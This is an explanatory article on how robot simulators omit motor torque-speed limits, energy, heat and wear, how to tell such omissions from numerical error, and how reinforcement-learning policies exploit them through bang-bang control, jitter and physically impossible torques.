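# Missing actuator limits, energy costs and wear in robot simulators

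## Motors in robot simulators: what is modelled and what is left out

A robot simulator is a program that computes how a jointed machine moves when its motors push on it. It stores the masses and shapes of the robot's parts, the positions of the joints and the rules of contact with the ground, and it updates the robot's motion in small time steps, often a few thousandths of a second each. Engineers use simulators to design machines and to test and train control software. Simulators usually model the motors in much less detail than the body. In many of them, a joint receives whatever torque (turning force) the software requests, at any speed, without using energy or having any lasting effect on the hardware.

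### Training in a simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy is a rule that turns observations, such as joint angles and the tilt of the trunk, into commands. At each step the policy outputs a command, and the simulator computes what happens next and a reward, a number that scores the result. For a walking robot, the reward might increase with forward speed and decrease after a fall. A series of these steps is called an episode. It usually lasts several seconds, and then the simulator resets the robot to a starting state. After a batch of episodes, an optimizer adjusts the numbers inside the policy so that commands that led to a high total reward become more likely, and the next batch begins.

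Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, estimate that learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions, which on a physical robot would mean months of continuous running, with falls and wear. A simulator can run many copies of the robot in parallel and faster than real time, and a simulated fall breaks nothing. In nearly all current work on walking robots, the policy is therefore trained in simulation and then moved to the hardware, where it often performs worse. Roboticists call this loss the sim-to-real gap. Bao and colleagues trace it to errors in the robot's masses, ground contact, sensing and the numerical solvers. They name the actuators (the motors with their electronics and gearing) as another major source, because simulators frequently idealize them as "perfect torque sources".

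A policy can command torque directly, but very often it commands a target angle for each joint, and a proportional-derivative (PD) controller converts the target into torque. The controller acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward the target and a damper that resists differences in speed. Isaac Lab's *isaaclab.actuators*, the actuator documentation of NVIDIA's robot-learning framework, gives the rule:

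torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) + damping × (target speed − actual speed) + any torque commanded directly

Stiffness and damping are the controller's gains. *Actuators*, from the documentation for mjlab, a learning framework built on the physics engine MuJoCo, includes an example knee with a stiffness of 80 newton-metres per radian. Suppose this knee is turning at 24 radians per second, almost four turns a second, and the commanded speed is the same but the commanded angle is half a radian further on. The damping term is then zero, and the spring term gives a requested torque of 80 × 0.5 = 40 newton-metres.

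### One command, two actuators

On a real robot, commands arrive late because the policy takes time to compute and the message has to cross a communication bus. The motors in all the joints draw power from the same battery, which has a finite voltage, and their total draw is called the bus power. The drive electronics that pass current to each motor have a maximum current, and they can usually apply only about 90% of the supply voltage, according to NVIDIA's *Articulation Joint Drive Performance Envelope*. Many drives also limit how fast the current can rise.

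Current in a motor's winding produces both torque and heat. Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model* distinguishes the continuous current, which a motor can carry indefinitely without overheating, from the peak current, which is typically five to ten times higher and permissible only for a short time. The available torque falls as the motor turns faster, because the turning motor generates a voltage against its supply, called back-EMF, which reduces the current. A gearbox then multiplies the torque and divides the speed before they reach the joint, typically losing 10 to 30% of the torque. The gearbox also has a maximum torque and a maximum input speed. Its teeth wear as they rub, and they have a little play between them, called backlash.

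mjlab's example knee has a continuous limit of 25 newton-metres. Its motor curve runs in a straight line from 50 newton-metres at standstill to nothing at 30 radians per second. At 24 radians per second that line leaves 10 newton-metres, a quarter of what the PD rule requested.

An ideal torque source has none of these stages. It delivers the full 40 newton-metres, or 25 if the modeller has set a fixed cap. Mechanical power is torque times speed, so at 24 radians per second the joint receives 960 watts without the cap and 600 with it, where the motor curve allows 240. The cap does little to correct this because it doesn't vary with speed. At 60 radians per second, twice the speed at which the motor's torque falls to zero, the capped source still delivers 25 newton-metres and can supply 1,500 watts for as long as the simulation runs.

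### What current simulators contain

Motor limits were a late addition to PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Modelling torque vs speed curve of motor*, a user signing as Dan asked whether a joint's torque could be made to fall with speed. The reply recommended writing a custom model and added, "We don't have a native electric motor model in PhysX." PhysX now has a substitute, the performance envelope, which bounds torque and speed with two straight lines. One lowers the available torque as speed rises, and the other lowers the attainable speed as torque rises. NVIDIA states that the envelope leaves out dynamic effects, temperature and high-frequency behaviour. The formulas also use absolute values, so a braking motor gets the same limit as a driving one, although a real motor can brake harder than it can drive at high speed.

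Isaac Lab, which runs on PhysX, offers several actuator classes. The ideal PD actuator applies the rule above and clips the resulting torque to a fixed maximum. The DCMotor class clips the torque to a torque-speed line instead and treats braking separately. Other classes add a delay, make the limit depend on the joint's angle, or replace the formula with a neural network trained on recordings from real actuators. Such a network can reproduce effects that nobody has written an equation for, as long as the recordings contain them.

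By default, Isaac Lab sets an actuator's torque and speed limits to infinity unless the configuration or the robot's description file supplies a value. For actuator classes that compute torque outside the physics engine, the engine's own torque cap is set to one billion so that it never takes effect. For implicit actuators, where the engine does the PD calculation, velocity_limit has no effect, and the speed limit is set through velocity_limit_sim instead. That field only makes the engine brake a joint that exceeds the limit, and does not reduce the torque as the joint approaches it.

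DCMotor can also overstate the torque a motor can sustain. Its documentation defines "continuous torque" as a maximum for a short period, whereas motor datasheets use the term for the torque a motor can hold indefinitely. Because the class does not track time or temperature, a user who enters the peak rating gets a simulated motor that can hold that torque indefinitely. That is perhaps five to ten times the real continuous torque, if Google DeepMind's range for current applies.

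mjlab describes plain PD control with a torque cap as "the most common starting point". Its DcMotorActuator is a software clamp much like Isaac Lab's, and its BuiltinDcMotorActuator passes the work to MuJoCo's electrical model.

Newton, an open-source physics engine for simulating large batches of robots, builds an actuator from stages: an optional delay, a controller, and optional clamps that limit torque to a fixed maximum, by a torque-speed line or by the joint's angle. Newton's *Actuators* says the first version lacks gear ratios, linkages, and the actuator's own inertia, friction and thermal effects. NVIDIA's *Newton Actuators* says the same stages also work with PhysX, and both documents still call the interface experimental. NVIDIA's *Set Up Actuators from Python* adds the clamp and the delay to a working PD example and notes that most real actuators need at least an effort limit.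 Newton 1.5.0 added new joint controllers, and the summary in Humanoid Guide's *Newton v1.5.0 adds vectorized joint control for robot simulation* mentions no model of heat, batteries or wear.

The most complete of these models is MuJoCo's dcmotor actuator, added in version 3.7.0 on April 14, 2026 (MuJoCo *Changelog*, 2026). It computes current and torque from voltage. Users can add the delay of the winding current, a winding temperature, the torque ripple from the magnets and a detailed friction model. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the model leaves out the loss of torque per ampere at high current, heating of the motor's iron, the weakening of hot magnets, and thermal derating, in which real drives reduce the permitted current to protect a hot motor. A hot winding in MuJoCo has more resistance and so gives less torque for the same voltage, but nothing switches it off, and there is no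 setting for the maximum winding temperature given in the motor's datasheet.

All the additions are off until the user supplies their parameters, including the voltage clamp, which matters most for speed. When dcmotor runs with a position or velocity target, its internal controller can apply an arbitrarily large voltage unless the user clamps it to a realistic supply voltage. Without the clamp, the controller can overcome any back-EMF by raising the voltage, so the actuator is again close to an ideal torque source, despite its electrical equations. Later releases, up to 3.11.0 of July 27, 2026, extended MuJoCo's actuators in other ways, such as adding a servo for ball joints, but the listed changes include no battery, derating or wear model.

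| Omission | What a user can switch on | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Torque-speed limit | Straight-line clamps in Isaac Lab, mjlab and Newton; NVIDIA's envelope in PhysX; a voltage limit in Google DeepMind's dcmotor | A fixed torque cap at every speed, or no cap |
| Shared power | Nothing ready-made; dcmotor takes a separate voltage limit for each motor | All joints can draw full power at once, and energy is free |
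| Heat | A winding temperature in dcmotor, which raises resistance but never cuts the current | The motor stays cold |
| Backlash | A construction with two joints in place of one in MuJoCo | Gears mesh without play |
| Friction | Static, dynamic and viscous friction in Isaac Lab; a stick-slip model in dcmotor; nothing in Newton's actuator stages | Zero in Isaac Lab unless the configuration or robot file gives a value |
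| Wear | Nothing ready-made | Every episode starts with new hardware |

### Why designers leave these things out

Simulators use simple motor models partly to save computation. Training needs millions of steps on many simulated robots, and every extra calculation runs at every joint in every step. NVIDIA presents its envelope as a fast, efficient and simple solution, and the envelope's two straight lines need about as little computation as a motor limit can.

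The data needed to model a motor are also often missing. PhysX lowers maximum torque as speed rises, but datasheets typically omit the slope, so a user has to read it off a performance curve, if the manufacturer publishes one. Google DeepMind reports that the coefficient for iron losses is typically missing from datasheets too. For friction, datasheets give the current that a motor draws when it spins freely. This single number is not enough to determine both dry friction and viscous drag, so the user must either assume that one of them dominates or measure at several speeds.

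Some motor effects are also hard to simulate because they happen much faster than a leg moves. This makes the equations stiff, which means that a simple integration method becomes unstable unless the time step is tiny. In the friction model of dcmotor, microscopic contact points behave like springs with a stiffness of at least 100,000 newton-metres per radian. At that minimum stiffness, with one newton-metre of friction and a speed of 10 radians per second, the simplest method needs steps shorter than two microseconds. A simulation that runs at 500 steps per second would need a thousand times as many. MuJoCo avoids this by solving the equation exactly within each step, so stiffness is no longer a good reason to leave out this effect, though it still discourages the modelling of others. mjlab warns that torque limits computed outside the physics engine are less robust numerically. Isaac Lab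 advises users to keep speed limits "sufficiently large" because a tight one can stop the solver from converging, but it also suggests retuning the gains instead.

Current takes time to build up in a motor's winding, and leaving this lag out of a simulator is harmless for some motors but not for others. Google DeepMind considers a model without the lag adequate if the current settles well within one time step. Bao and colleagues write that neglecting the lag often encourages policies that are too aggressive or badly timed and that become unstable on hardware. The two positions are compatible, because a lag of a tenth of a millisecond is negligible within a two-millisecond step, while a lag of five milliseconds lasts more than two steps.

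A person who programs motions by hand in such a simulator might never notice a missing limit, because they would choose speeds from experience with real machines, try a few dozen motions, and discard any that looked violent even if the program accepted it. An optimizer instead runs through tens of millions of steps, many with partly random commands, so it reaches combinations of torque and speed that no engineer would think of trying. If driving the knee with 40 newton-metres at 24 radians per second makes the robot run faster, and the equations allow it and the reward doesn't penalise it, the updates will push the policy toward that motion.

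## Telling a missing limit from a numerical error

When a policy that ran well in simulation fails on the robot, numerical error is an obvious possible cause. Each time step adds a small error, and these can build up over a long run. An engineer can shorten the step and train again, which will help if the steps caused the failure. But if the simulated knee was receiving 40 newton-metres at a speed where its motor can supply only 10, a shorter step will compute the motion more accurately without making it possible for the real motor.

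### Four kinds of error

Write x for the robot's joint angles and speeds, and u for the torques its controller requests. A simulator with ideal torque sources solves

x′ = f(x, u)

where x′ is the rate of change of x, and f contains the masses, the geometry, gravity and contact. The real robot is closer to

x′ = f(x, sat(u; x, z))

z′ = g(x, u, z)

The function sat, short for saturation, turns the requested torque into the torque the actuator can deliver at that moment. The variable z is the hardware's hidden state, such as winding temperature, battery charge and wear, and g describes how use changes that state. Four things can go wrong.

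| Error | In the equations | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | The solver's output differs from the exact solution of x′ = f(x, u) | A smaller step or a better method |
| Wrong parameter | f has the right form but a wrong constant, such as a link's mass | Measurement or fitting |
| Omitted constraint | u stands where sat(u; x, z) should | A new term |
| Omitted state | z and its equation are absent | A new variable that carries over between episodes |

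Engineers who simulate aircraft and reactors have long distinguished numerical error from errors in the model. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) uses the US Department of Defense's definitions, with one addition. Verification determines whether a program faithfully implements its developer's model and, as the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics added in its 1998 guide, solves it accurately. Validation determines how well the model represents the real world for its intended uses. Verification therefore doesn't compare the model with real motors. A simulator with ideal torque sources can pass every verification test even though it omits actuator limits, and a safety proof built on the same equations omits them too.

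Roy and Oberkampf, in *Simulation Verification and Validation*, write the total error of a simulation as the sum of four parts: numerical approximation, mistakes in the algorithm or code, model error, and error in the measurements used for comparison. Model error includes wrong parameters, omitted constraints and omitted states, which robotics needs to separate because their remedies differ. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, similarly list modelling choices, parameter values, numerical integrators and unmodelled effects such as heat and wear as separate sources of mismatch in the dynamics.

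### A joint driven for a tenth of a second

Suppose a joint with an inertia of 0.5 kg·m² starts at rest and a controller requests 100 newton-metres for 0.1 seconds. With an ideal torque source, the joint accelerates at 100 / 0.5 = 200 rad/s², reaches 200 × 0.1 = 20 rad/s and turns through ½ × 200 × 0.1² = 1 radian. These are the exact solutions of the simulator's equations.

A physics engine approximates a joint's motion in small time steps. Semi-implicit Euler, a common method, first updates the speed and then moves the joint at the new speed for the whole step. Because the joint is accelerating, the new speed is higher than the average speed over the step, so the final angle comes out too large. In this example, the exact final angle is 1 radian, but the method gives 1.05 radians with a step of 5 milliseconds and 1.005 radians with a step of 0.5 milliseconds. The final speed is exact in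 both cases.

Now give the joint a motor whose torque falls in a straight line from 100 newton-metres at standstill to nothing at 25 rad/s. Writing ω for the speed, the equation becomes

ω′ = 200 (1 − ω/25), with the solution ω = 25 (1 − e^(−8t))

After 0.1 seconds the real joint has turned through 0.78 radians and reached 13.8 rad/s. The exact solution of the simulator's equations overstates the angle by 28% and the speed by 45%, and it gives the joint 100 joules of kinetic energy when the real one has 47. Shrinking the time step brings the simulated angle down from 1.05 radians toward 1.00, but no lower. If the modeller keeps the crude 5-millisecond step and adds the motor's torque-speed line, the simulated angle is 0.83 radians, about 6% too large.

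An engineer can use this comparison as a general test by running the same commands at several step sizes and checking where the results settle. Roy and Oberkampf explain that the error from finite steps generally shrinks in proportion to hᵖ, where h is the step size and p is the method's order of accuracy. Here p is 1, so a step ten times smaller leaves a tenth of the error. Richardson extrapolation uses this rate to estimate the result at a step of zero as (10 × 1.005 − 1.05) / 9 = 1.000 radians. Any difference between that value and the hardware result comes from something other than the step size. The acceptable numerical error depends on the job, and Roy (2013), in *Solution verification*, asks whether the approximation is accurate enough for its intended use.

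When the test is run on a whole robot, only the physics step should shrink. The policy should keep sending commands at its usual rate, since changing that rate changes the problem. Contact with the ground can amplify tiny differences until two runs no longer resemble each other, so short stretches of motion are easier to compare than long ones. Convergence also doesn't rule out a programming mistake. Roy and Oberkampf warn that a faulty algorithm can converge at the proper rate to the wrong solution, and they recommend checking the code on problems with a known answer. The ideal joint is one such problem, with an answer of exactly 1 radian.

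A single comparison with hardware can mislead even when the numbers agree. In each step, explicit Euler moves the joint at the speed it had when the step began, so it underestimates the angle. With a 20-millisecond step it gives 0.80 radians, within 3% of the real joint, because the numerical error offsets most of the error from the missing limit. Shortening the step makes the agreement worse. Oberkampf and colleagues want models judged on "the right answers for the right reasons". Checking the speed, which is still 20 rad/s in the simulator, would expose the coincidence.

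Fitting a parameter can also hide a missing limit. Lowering the simulated torque from 100 to 77.9 newton-metres makes the ideal source reproduce the measured rotation of 0.78 radians. But for a push of 0.2 seconds, the fitted simulator predicts 3.1 radians and a speed of 31 rad/s, while the real joint turns 2.5 radians and cannot exceed 25 rad/s however long the push lasts. For this reason, Oberkampf and colleagues doubt that a calibrated model is a sound starting point for predictions far from the test conditions.

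Repeating an experiment reveals a state that the simulator omits. Suppose the supply voltage drops by a tenth between two pushes. The motor's torque at standstill and its top speed also fall by a tenth, so the same command from the same starting position turns the joint 0.70 radians instead of 0.78. The simulator returns the same angle for both pushes. A steady drift in the hardware results over many repetitions suggests that something is running down or heating up, since random variation would scatter them in both directions.

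### What an optimizer does with each error

Numerical errors can go in either direction. On the ideal joint with a 5-millisecond step, semi-implicit Euler gives 5% too much travel and explicit Euler 5% too little. But removing an actuator limit can only add to the available motions, because the ideal source can deliver every torque the real motor can, and more. Training searches for the best score, and if nothing else differs, the best score in the simulator without the limit is therefore at least as high as the best score with it.

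Leaving out limits on torque, speed or power makes a simulated task easier, but other omissions can make it harder. For example, friction in a gearbox can help a robot hold a pose, so leaving it out may make that task harder. An error that makes a task easier doesn't prove that a limit is missing, because Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies also exploit "simulator-specific corner cases", some of which are numerical. Replaying the motion with a smaller time step usually distinguishes the two, because an exploit that depends on the step size changes or disappears.

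The error from a missing limit also grows as the policy improves. A reward for moving the joint further will favour longer and harder pushes, and this is what happens to the two errors at a fixed torque and a fixed 5-millisecond step:

| Length of push | Angle with an ideal source | Angle with the real motor | Excess from the missing limit | Excess from the time step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 0.0100 rad | 0.0097 rad | 3% | 50% |
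| 0.1 s | 1.00 rad | 0.78 rad | 28% | 5% |
| 0.2 s | 4.00 rad | 2.51 rad | 60% | 2.5% |

An engineer who checked only the shortest push would conclude that the time step was the problem and the motor model was fine. With further training, the policy shifts to the longer pushes lower in the table, where the motor model is the problem and the time step is fine.

Recorded data can fail to reveal a missing limit. In mjlab's example knee, the motor's torque-speed line crosses the 25 newton-metre cap at 15 rad/s. Below that speed, a simulator with only the fixed cap and one with the full motor curve give identical torques. A team could therefore record hours of gentle walking and find that the capped simulator predicts held-out data as well as the one with the full curve.

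Oberkampf and colleagues distinguish a model's validation domain, the conditions in which experiments have confirmed it, from its application domain, the conditions in which people want to use it. In most engineering design, the validation domain covers the application domain because engineers know in advance roughly what their product will do. In reinforcement learning, the optimizer determines the application domain and can leave the validation domain without anyone deciding that it should.

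Some standard measures of simulator quality can also miss a missing limit. Aljalbout and colleagues define the dynamics gap as an average difference over states and actions drawn from the real system. They also describe an easier check, which replays recorded real commands in the simulator and compares the motion. The replay will reveal a missing limit if the recording includes commands that drove the motors to their limits, but not if it contains only easy motions, however long it is.

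### A learned simulator trained without falls

The same thing can happen when a neural network replaces the equations. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, November 2026) examined the Robotic World Model, a published network that predicts the next state of the four-legged robot ANYmal D from its recent states and joint commands. A policy can train on these predictions alone. The recording released with the network contains 200 seconds of simulated trotting on flat ground, during which the robot never falls.

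Singh rebuilt the network, trained three versions on this recording, and trained a policy inside each. Singh then ran the policies in a separate MuJoCo physics model of the robot, where all three fell in every one of their 80 episodes. A policy trained in the originally released network, which had learned from far more data, fell in 10% of its episodes. Yet in the networks they were trained in, the three failing policies had higher predicted returns (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79) than the policy from the released network had in its own (2.07).

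The rebuilt networks rarely predicted falls. At most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in one. Even when given the true history before a real fall, the networks predicted it within 0.2 seconds in only 0 to 12% of cases. They were accurate on held-out recordings, but those showed the same flawless trot. The failing policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded ones as those of the expert policy released with the network. For the policy trained in the released network, the ratio was 1.9.

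Falls are an outcome, not a motor limit, but leaving them out similarly raised the score, and held-out data did not reveal the error. It is less certain that the lack of falls was the main cause, because the three rebuilt networks also lacked the penalty for uncertain predictions that the follow-up method uses. When Singh added this penalty with a network that did predict falls, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode. Training on 6 million transitions from more varied motion did not produce a walking policy either, which Singh attributes partly to design mistakes in those simulators. The whole study used simulated data and one robot, with no hardware.

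In a later experiment in the audit, Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released network on data from the physics model. All 18 became more accurate at predicting one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced failing policies. Singh does not know why. The result at least shows that better short-range prediction of recorded motion did not indicate how a policy would behave inside these networks.

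### Whether randomization covers an omission

Domain randomization trains a policy on many variants of the simulator, with different masses, friction, delays and other parameters, so that the policy tolerates errors in these values. A policy that tolerates enough variation might also tolerate a missing torque limit, in which case the distinction between a wrong parameter and an omitted constraint would matter little in practice. Aljalbout and colleagues lean toward this view. They write that randomization can reduce all kinds of reality gap, and they cite work that uses real data to choose ranges that compensate for unmodelled effects.

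Suppose the trainer varies the example joint's torque between 60 and 100 newton-metres. Torque doesn't fall with speed in any variant, so each still accelerates at a constant rate, and even the weakest passes 25 rad/s after about 0.21 seconds. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) makes the general point that randomizing parameters is equivalent to adding a disturbance torque at the joints, and that the simulator's equations fix the form of this disturbance. Transfer works only if the real mismatch is among the disturbances those equations can produce. The paper gives simplified actuator models as one reason why it may not be.

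A wide enough range gives some protection. At 20 rad/s the real motor has 20 newton-metres left, so a policy trained with torque limits from 20 to 100 has at least trained with a joint that weak. But it has also trained with that limit at standstill, where the real motor can deliver 100, so it will probably move more cautiously than it needs to. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) also notes that too broad a range can make policies over-conservative and slow their training, without guaranteeing that the real system lies inside it. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, neither narrow nor broad randomization covers unmodelled contact or execution effects.

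*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) reviews work from 2018 on four-legged robots in which randomizing the dynamics alone was not enough. The researchers first had to improve the actuator model, and then randomized only the remaining uncertainty. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports significant transfer problems on the Unitree Go1, a small quadruped, until its developers added a neural network trained on recordings from the robot's joints. They also used domain randomization, so the two methods complement each other.

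*Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (Antonova and Cruciani, 2017) offers evidence for both sides. The task was to swing a tool to a chosen angle while a Baxter robot held it loosely in its gripper. Policies trained in V-REP, a general-purpose simulator with detailed physics but idealized control, failed completely and dropped the tool. Antonova and Cruciani then wrote a much simpler simulator, with 10% noise on friction and randomized delays of up to 10% in the robot's response. Policies trained in it succeeded in about 93% of trials with one tool and 83% with another whose friction had not been matched in the simulator. Crude physics with randomization was good enough for this task. But the simple simulator also included delayed, imprecise control, which V-REP had left out, and the two simulators differed in too many ways to attribute the result to any single difference.

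Jakobi (1997) makes the best case for randomization in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*. He argues that a simulator can be inaccurate and incomplete as long as the controller doesn't depend on the parts that are wrong. He divides a simulation into a base set of features that have a counterpart in reality and "implementation aspects" that exist only because the program has to return something. The designer varies the implementation aspects at random from trial to trial. A controller that relies on them will sometimes fail, so selection favours controllers that don't use them.

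Jakobi tested this with a small wheeled robot that had to turn left or right in a T-shaped maze, depending on which side a light had shone from earlier. His simulator moved the robot abruptly from one straight corridor into another instead of modelling the T-junction. Where the real junction would have been behind the robot, the simulated sensors returned high, low or random values in different trials. The controllers still worked in the real maze. He also insisted on varying conditions between trials, not just within them. In earlier experiments, controllers had learned to use simulated noise that was present in every trial, and failed on the real robot.

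The method would suit a missing torque limit. For mjlab's knee, a designer could vary the torque above 15 rad/s between trials, from full strength to none, and the policy would learn to stay below that speed without anyone measuring the motor curve. But the designer must first notice that torque at high speed is one of the unreliable features. Jakobi calls identifying such features the hardest part. He also warns that no reliable controller will evolve if there is too much variation, and that a designer who excludes too many real features may leave the controller with too little to do its task.

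Randomization can compensate for an effect missing from the simulator once someone has recognized the omission and added a variable parameter to represent it. Hidden hardware states are harder to handle this way. Starting each episode at a random battery voltage prepares a policy for a weak battery, but the policy can learn that its own hard pushes drain the battery only if the simulator includes the equation for how the hidden state z changes.

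### Where the classes overlap

Whether an error is a wrong parameter or an omitted constraint depends partly on how the program is written. Isaac Lab's default torque limit is infinity, which could be called a missing limit or a limit with an absurd value. Users can fix it by entering a finite number. If a simulator has no variable for temperature, changing a parameter value can't fix the omission.

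The AIAA guide classifies errors differently. As Oberkampf and colleagues report, it separates acknowledged errors, whose origin is known and which can in principle be measured, from unacknowledged errors, or blunders. Finite time steps and deliberate simplifications of the physics are both acknowledged errors, so a designer who knowingly leaves out the motor curve makes the same kind of error as one who chooses a coarse time step. This grouping helps with keeping records, but it doesn't indicate which repair will work. The same omission can also fall into either category, depending on whether the person knows about it. A user who sets Isaac Lab's velocity_limit for an implicit actuator, unaware that the field has no effect there, is making an unacknowledged error.

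Numerical problems can also lead developers to leave out a physical effect. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes how early simulators modelled ground contact with springs and dampers. Soft springs let the feet sink too far into the ground, and stiff ones needed very small time steps. Later simulators switched to equations for rigid contact, which run faster but ignore how the surfaces deform. An accurate friction model is also numerically stiff, so developers may have to choose between accepting numerical error at a practical time step and leaving the friction term out.

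Reducing the time step can still distinguish a missing limit from a numerical error, but the results begin to converge only once the step is below the method's stability limit. For the friction example in the previous section, that limit was two microseconds. With the stiff term, going from 5 milliseconds to 0.5 milliseconds may bring no improvement because both steps are far too long for the method to be stable. An engineer who stops refining too early could mistake a numerical error for missing physics.

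## Recognizing a policy that exploits missing limits

To tell whether a policy depends on a missing limit, an engineer has to examine the policy's commands and torques, because a simulator can lack a limit that the policy never comes near. Three symptoms are common: commands that jump between their largest and smallest values (bang-bang control), commands that fluctuate rapidly for no purpose (jitter), and torques that no real motor could deliver at the speed it is turning. Bang-bang control and some jitter also occur in policies that work on real robots, so neither alone shows that a policy exploits a missing limit.

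### Bang-bang control

Let s be the robot's state and a the command to one joint, where 1 means full torque one way and −1 full torque the other way. With an ideal torque source, the rate of change of the state is linear in the command:

s′ = f(s) + g(s)a

Suppose training maximizes the total of r(s) − c(a) over an episode, where r is the reward for the state and c is the cost of effort. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, analyse this problem with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem of optimal control. The principle uses a vector p, the costate, which measures how much a small change in each state variable now would add to the reward still to come. At every moment, the optimal command must maximize

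H = r(s) − c(a) + pᵀ(f(s) + g(s)a)

If effort is free, the command appears only in the term pᵀg(s)a. Write σ for pᵀg(s). The term σa is a straight line in a, and a sloping line has its highest point at one end of the allowed range. The best command is therefore 1 when σ is positive and −1 when it is negative. Half torque is never better, however gentle the task looks. A cost of effort changes the answer:

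| Cost of effort c(a) | Best command |
|---|---|
| None | 1 or −1, depending on the sign of σ |
| Absolute value of a | 0 while σ is between −1 and 1, full torque otherwise |
| a² | σ/2, up to the limits |

Heat in a motor's winding grows with the square of the current, so a simulator that ignores heat omits a penalty that would favour intermediate commands over extreme ones.

Seyde and colleagues then tested how much standard simulated tasks depend on intermediate commands. A policy normally draws each command from a Gaussian (bell curve), so it can choose any value in the range. They replaced the Gaussian with a weighted coin toss between the two extremes and trained both kinds of policy with four learning algorithms on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that run, walk or balance. The two-valued policies generally matched the Gaussian ones. One exception was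 a version of the cart-and-pole balancing task that penalized effort. The two-valued policy balanced the pole but kept incurring the penalty because it couldn't choose a small command.

The Gaussian policies also often used extreme commands, particularly on the finger, walker and quadruped tasks. Large commands help a policy explore more of the state space, which might have helped the two-valued policies during training. To separate this effect from the final behaviour, Seyde and colleagues trained new two-valued and Gaussian policies to imitate finished Gaussian ones. The new two-valued policies did about as well as the new Gaussian ones on every body except the humanoid. Both kinds of policy also coped similarly with sensor noise, delayed readings and changes in mass or friction. All the tests were simulated, and the disturbances did not include motor limits.

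Penalizing effort reduced the switching, but it also changed exploration. When rewards were sparse, Gaussian policies learned to reduce effort before finding any reward and failed the task. Two-valued policies couldn't reduce their effort, so they kept exploring and succeeded. With ordinary rewards, penalizing the quadruped's commands made them smaller and smoother but lowered its score on the original task. A lower score after adding an effort penalty is therefore weak evidence that the old score came from an exploit, since the new policy may have explored less.

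Bang-bang control can also be the best choice on real hardware. Seyde and colleagues note that it is often provably optimal for finishing a task in minimum time. For example, the joint from the previous section has an inertia of 0.5 kg·m² and an ideal source of 100 newton-metres. The fastest way for it to turn one radian and stop is to accelerate at full torque for half the distance and brake at full torque for the rest, which takes 0.14 seconds. With a real motor whose torque falls to zero at 25 rad/s, and braking limited to 100 newton-metres, the fastest motion is again full drive followed by full braking, and it takes 0.15 seconds. The commands look much the same in both cases, but at 14 rad/s the ideal source still delivers 100 newton-metres, while the motor can deliver only 43.

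A forestry vehicle provides an example of bang-bang control on hardware that responds slowly. In *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning*, Wiberg, Wallin and colleagues (2023) trained policies to drive a six-wheeled vehicle with hydraulic steering and suspension. They trained policy A without delays, sensor noise or a penalty for changing commands, policy B with only the penalty, and policies C1 and C2 with all three. The real throttle took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds to respond, and the policies sent ten commands a second.

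In simulation, all four policies moved the vehicle smoothly, and A scored best. On the real vehicle, A's throttle and steering commands switched between extremes, its score fell sharply, and the team could hear that the hydraulic motors had trouble building up and releasing pressure. B followed a wiggly path and reached one of three targets, while C1 reached two and C2 reached all three. A lacked both the delays and the penalty, so its failure can't be blamed on the missing delays alone. Wiberg and colleagues attribute the switching mainly to the missing penalty. The difference between B and the C policies suggests that training with delays and noise also helped, although there were only three runs of each, and a positioning error left A with one usable path.

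### Jitter

Many rewards depend on where the body is and how it moves, but not on how often the command changes. Suppose a policy sends 50 commands a second to the joint above, alternating between 5 and −5 newton-metres when zero would do. Because of its inertia, the joint rocks through only about 0.001 radians, or 0.06 degrees, and the reward is almost the same as with a steady command of zero. Training therefore does little to discourage the alternation.

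When σ is zero, H is the same for every command, so Pontryagin's principle doesn't determine which one to choose. Control theorists call a stretch of time where σ stays at zero a singular arc. If only extreme commands are allowed there, a policy may have to switch endlessly between them to approximate an intermediate command, which is called chattering.

A real motor making the alternating motion would heat its winding as much as if it held 5 newton-metres continuously, and its gears would reverse 50 times a second. Training for smoother commands cut a real quadrotor drone's power consumption by almost 80% in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020). *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks* (2019) traces the problem to simulators that let commands take effect instantly and change arbitrarily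 fast. Policies trained in them can perform very well in simulation but then set off oscillations in the real robot's flexible parts.

A policy that jitters more may also score better. In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated 80-kilogram humanoid to follow recorded human motions. Removing the penalties on effort and abrupt commands raised success from 98.2% to 99.5% on one held-out set and from 91.8% to 95.3% on a harder set. It also raised the share of command variation between 8 and 25 Hz from 0.9% to 6.3%, and the share rose in 4,309 of 4,319 clips. Part of the gain in success was possible without the added jitter, since a variant that discouraged abrupt commands by another method succeeded on 99.0% and 93.4% of the two sets with a share of only 0.7%.

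### Impossible strength

The most direct sign of a missing torque-speed limit is a joint that produces more torque than its motor could at that speed, whether or not the command is smooth. The capped mjlab knee does this at 24 rad/s. In *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, a paper on a sprinting robot, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call the general problem "non-physical policy exploitation."

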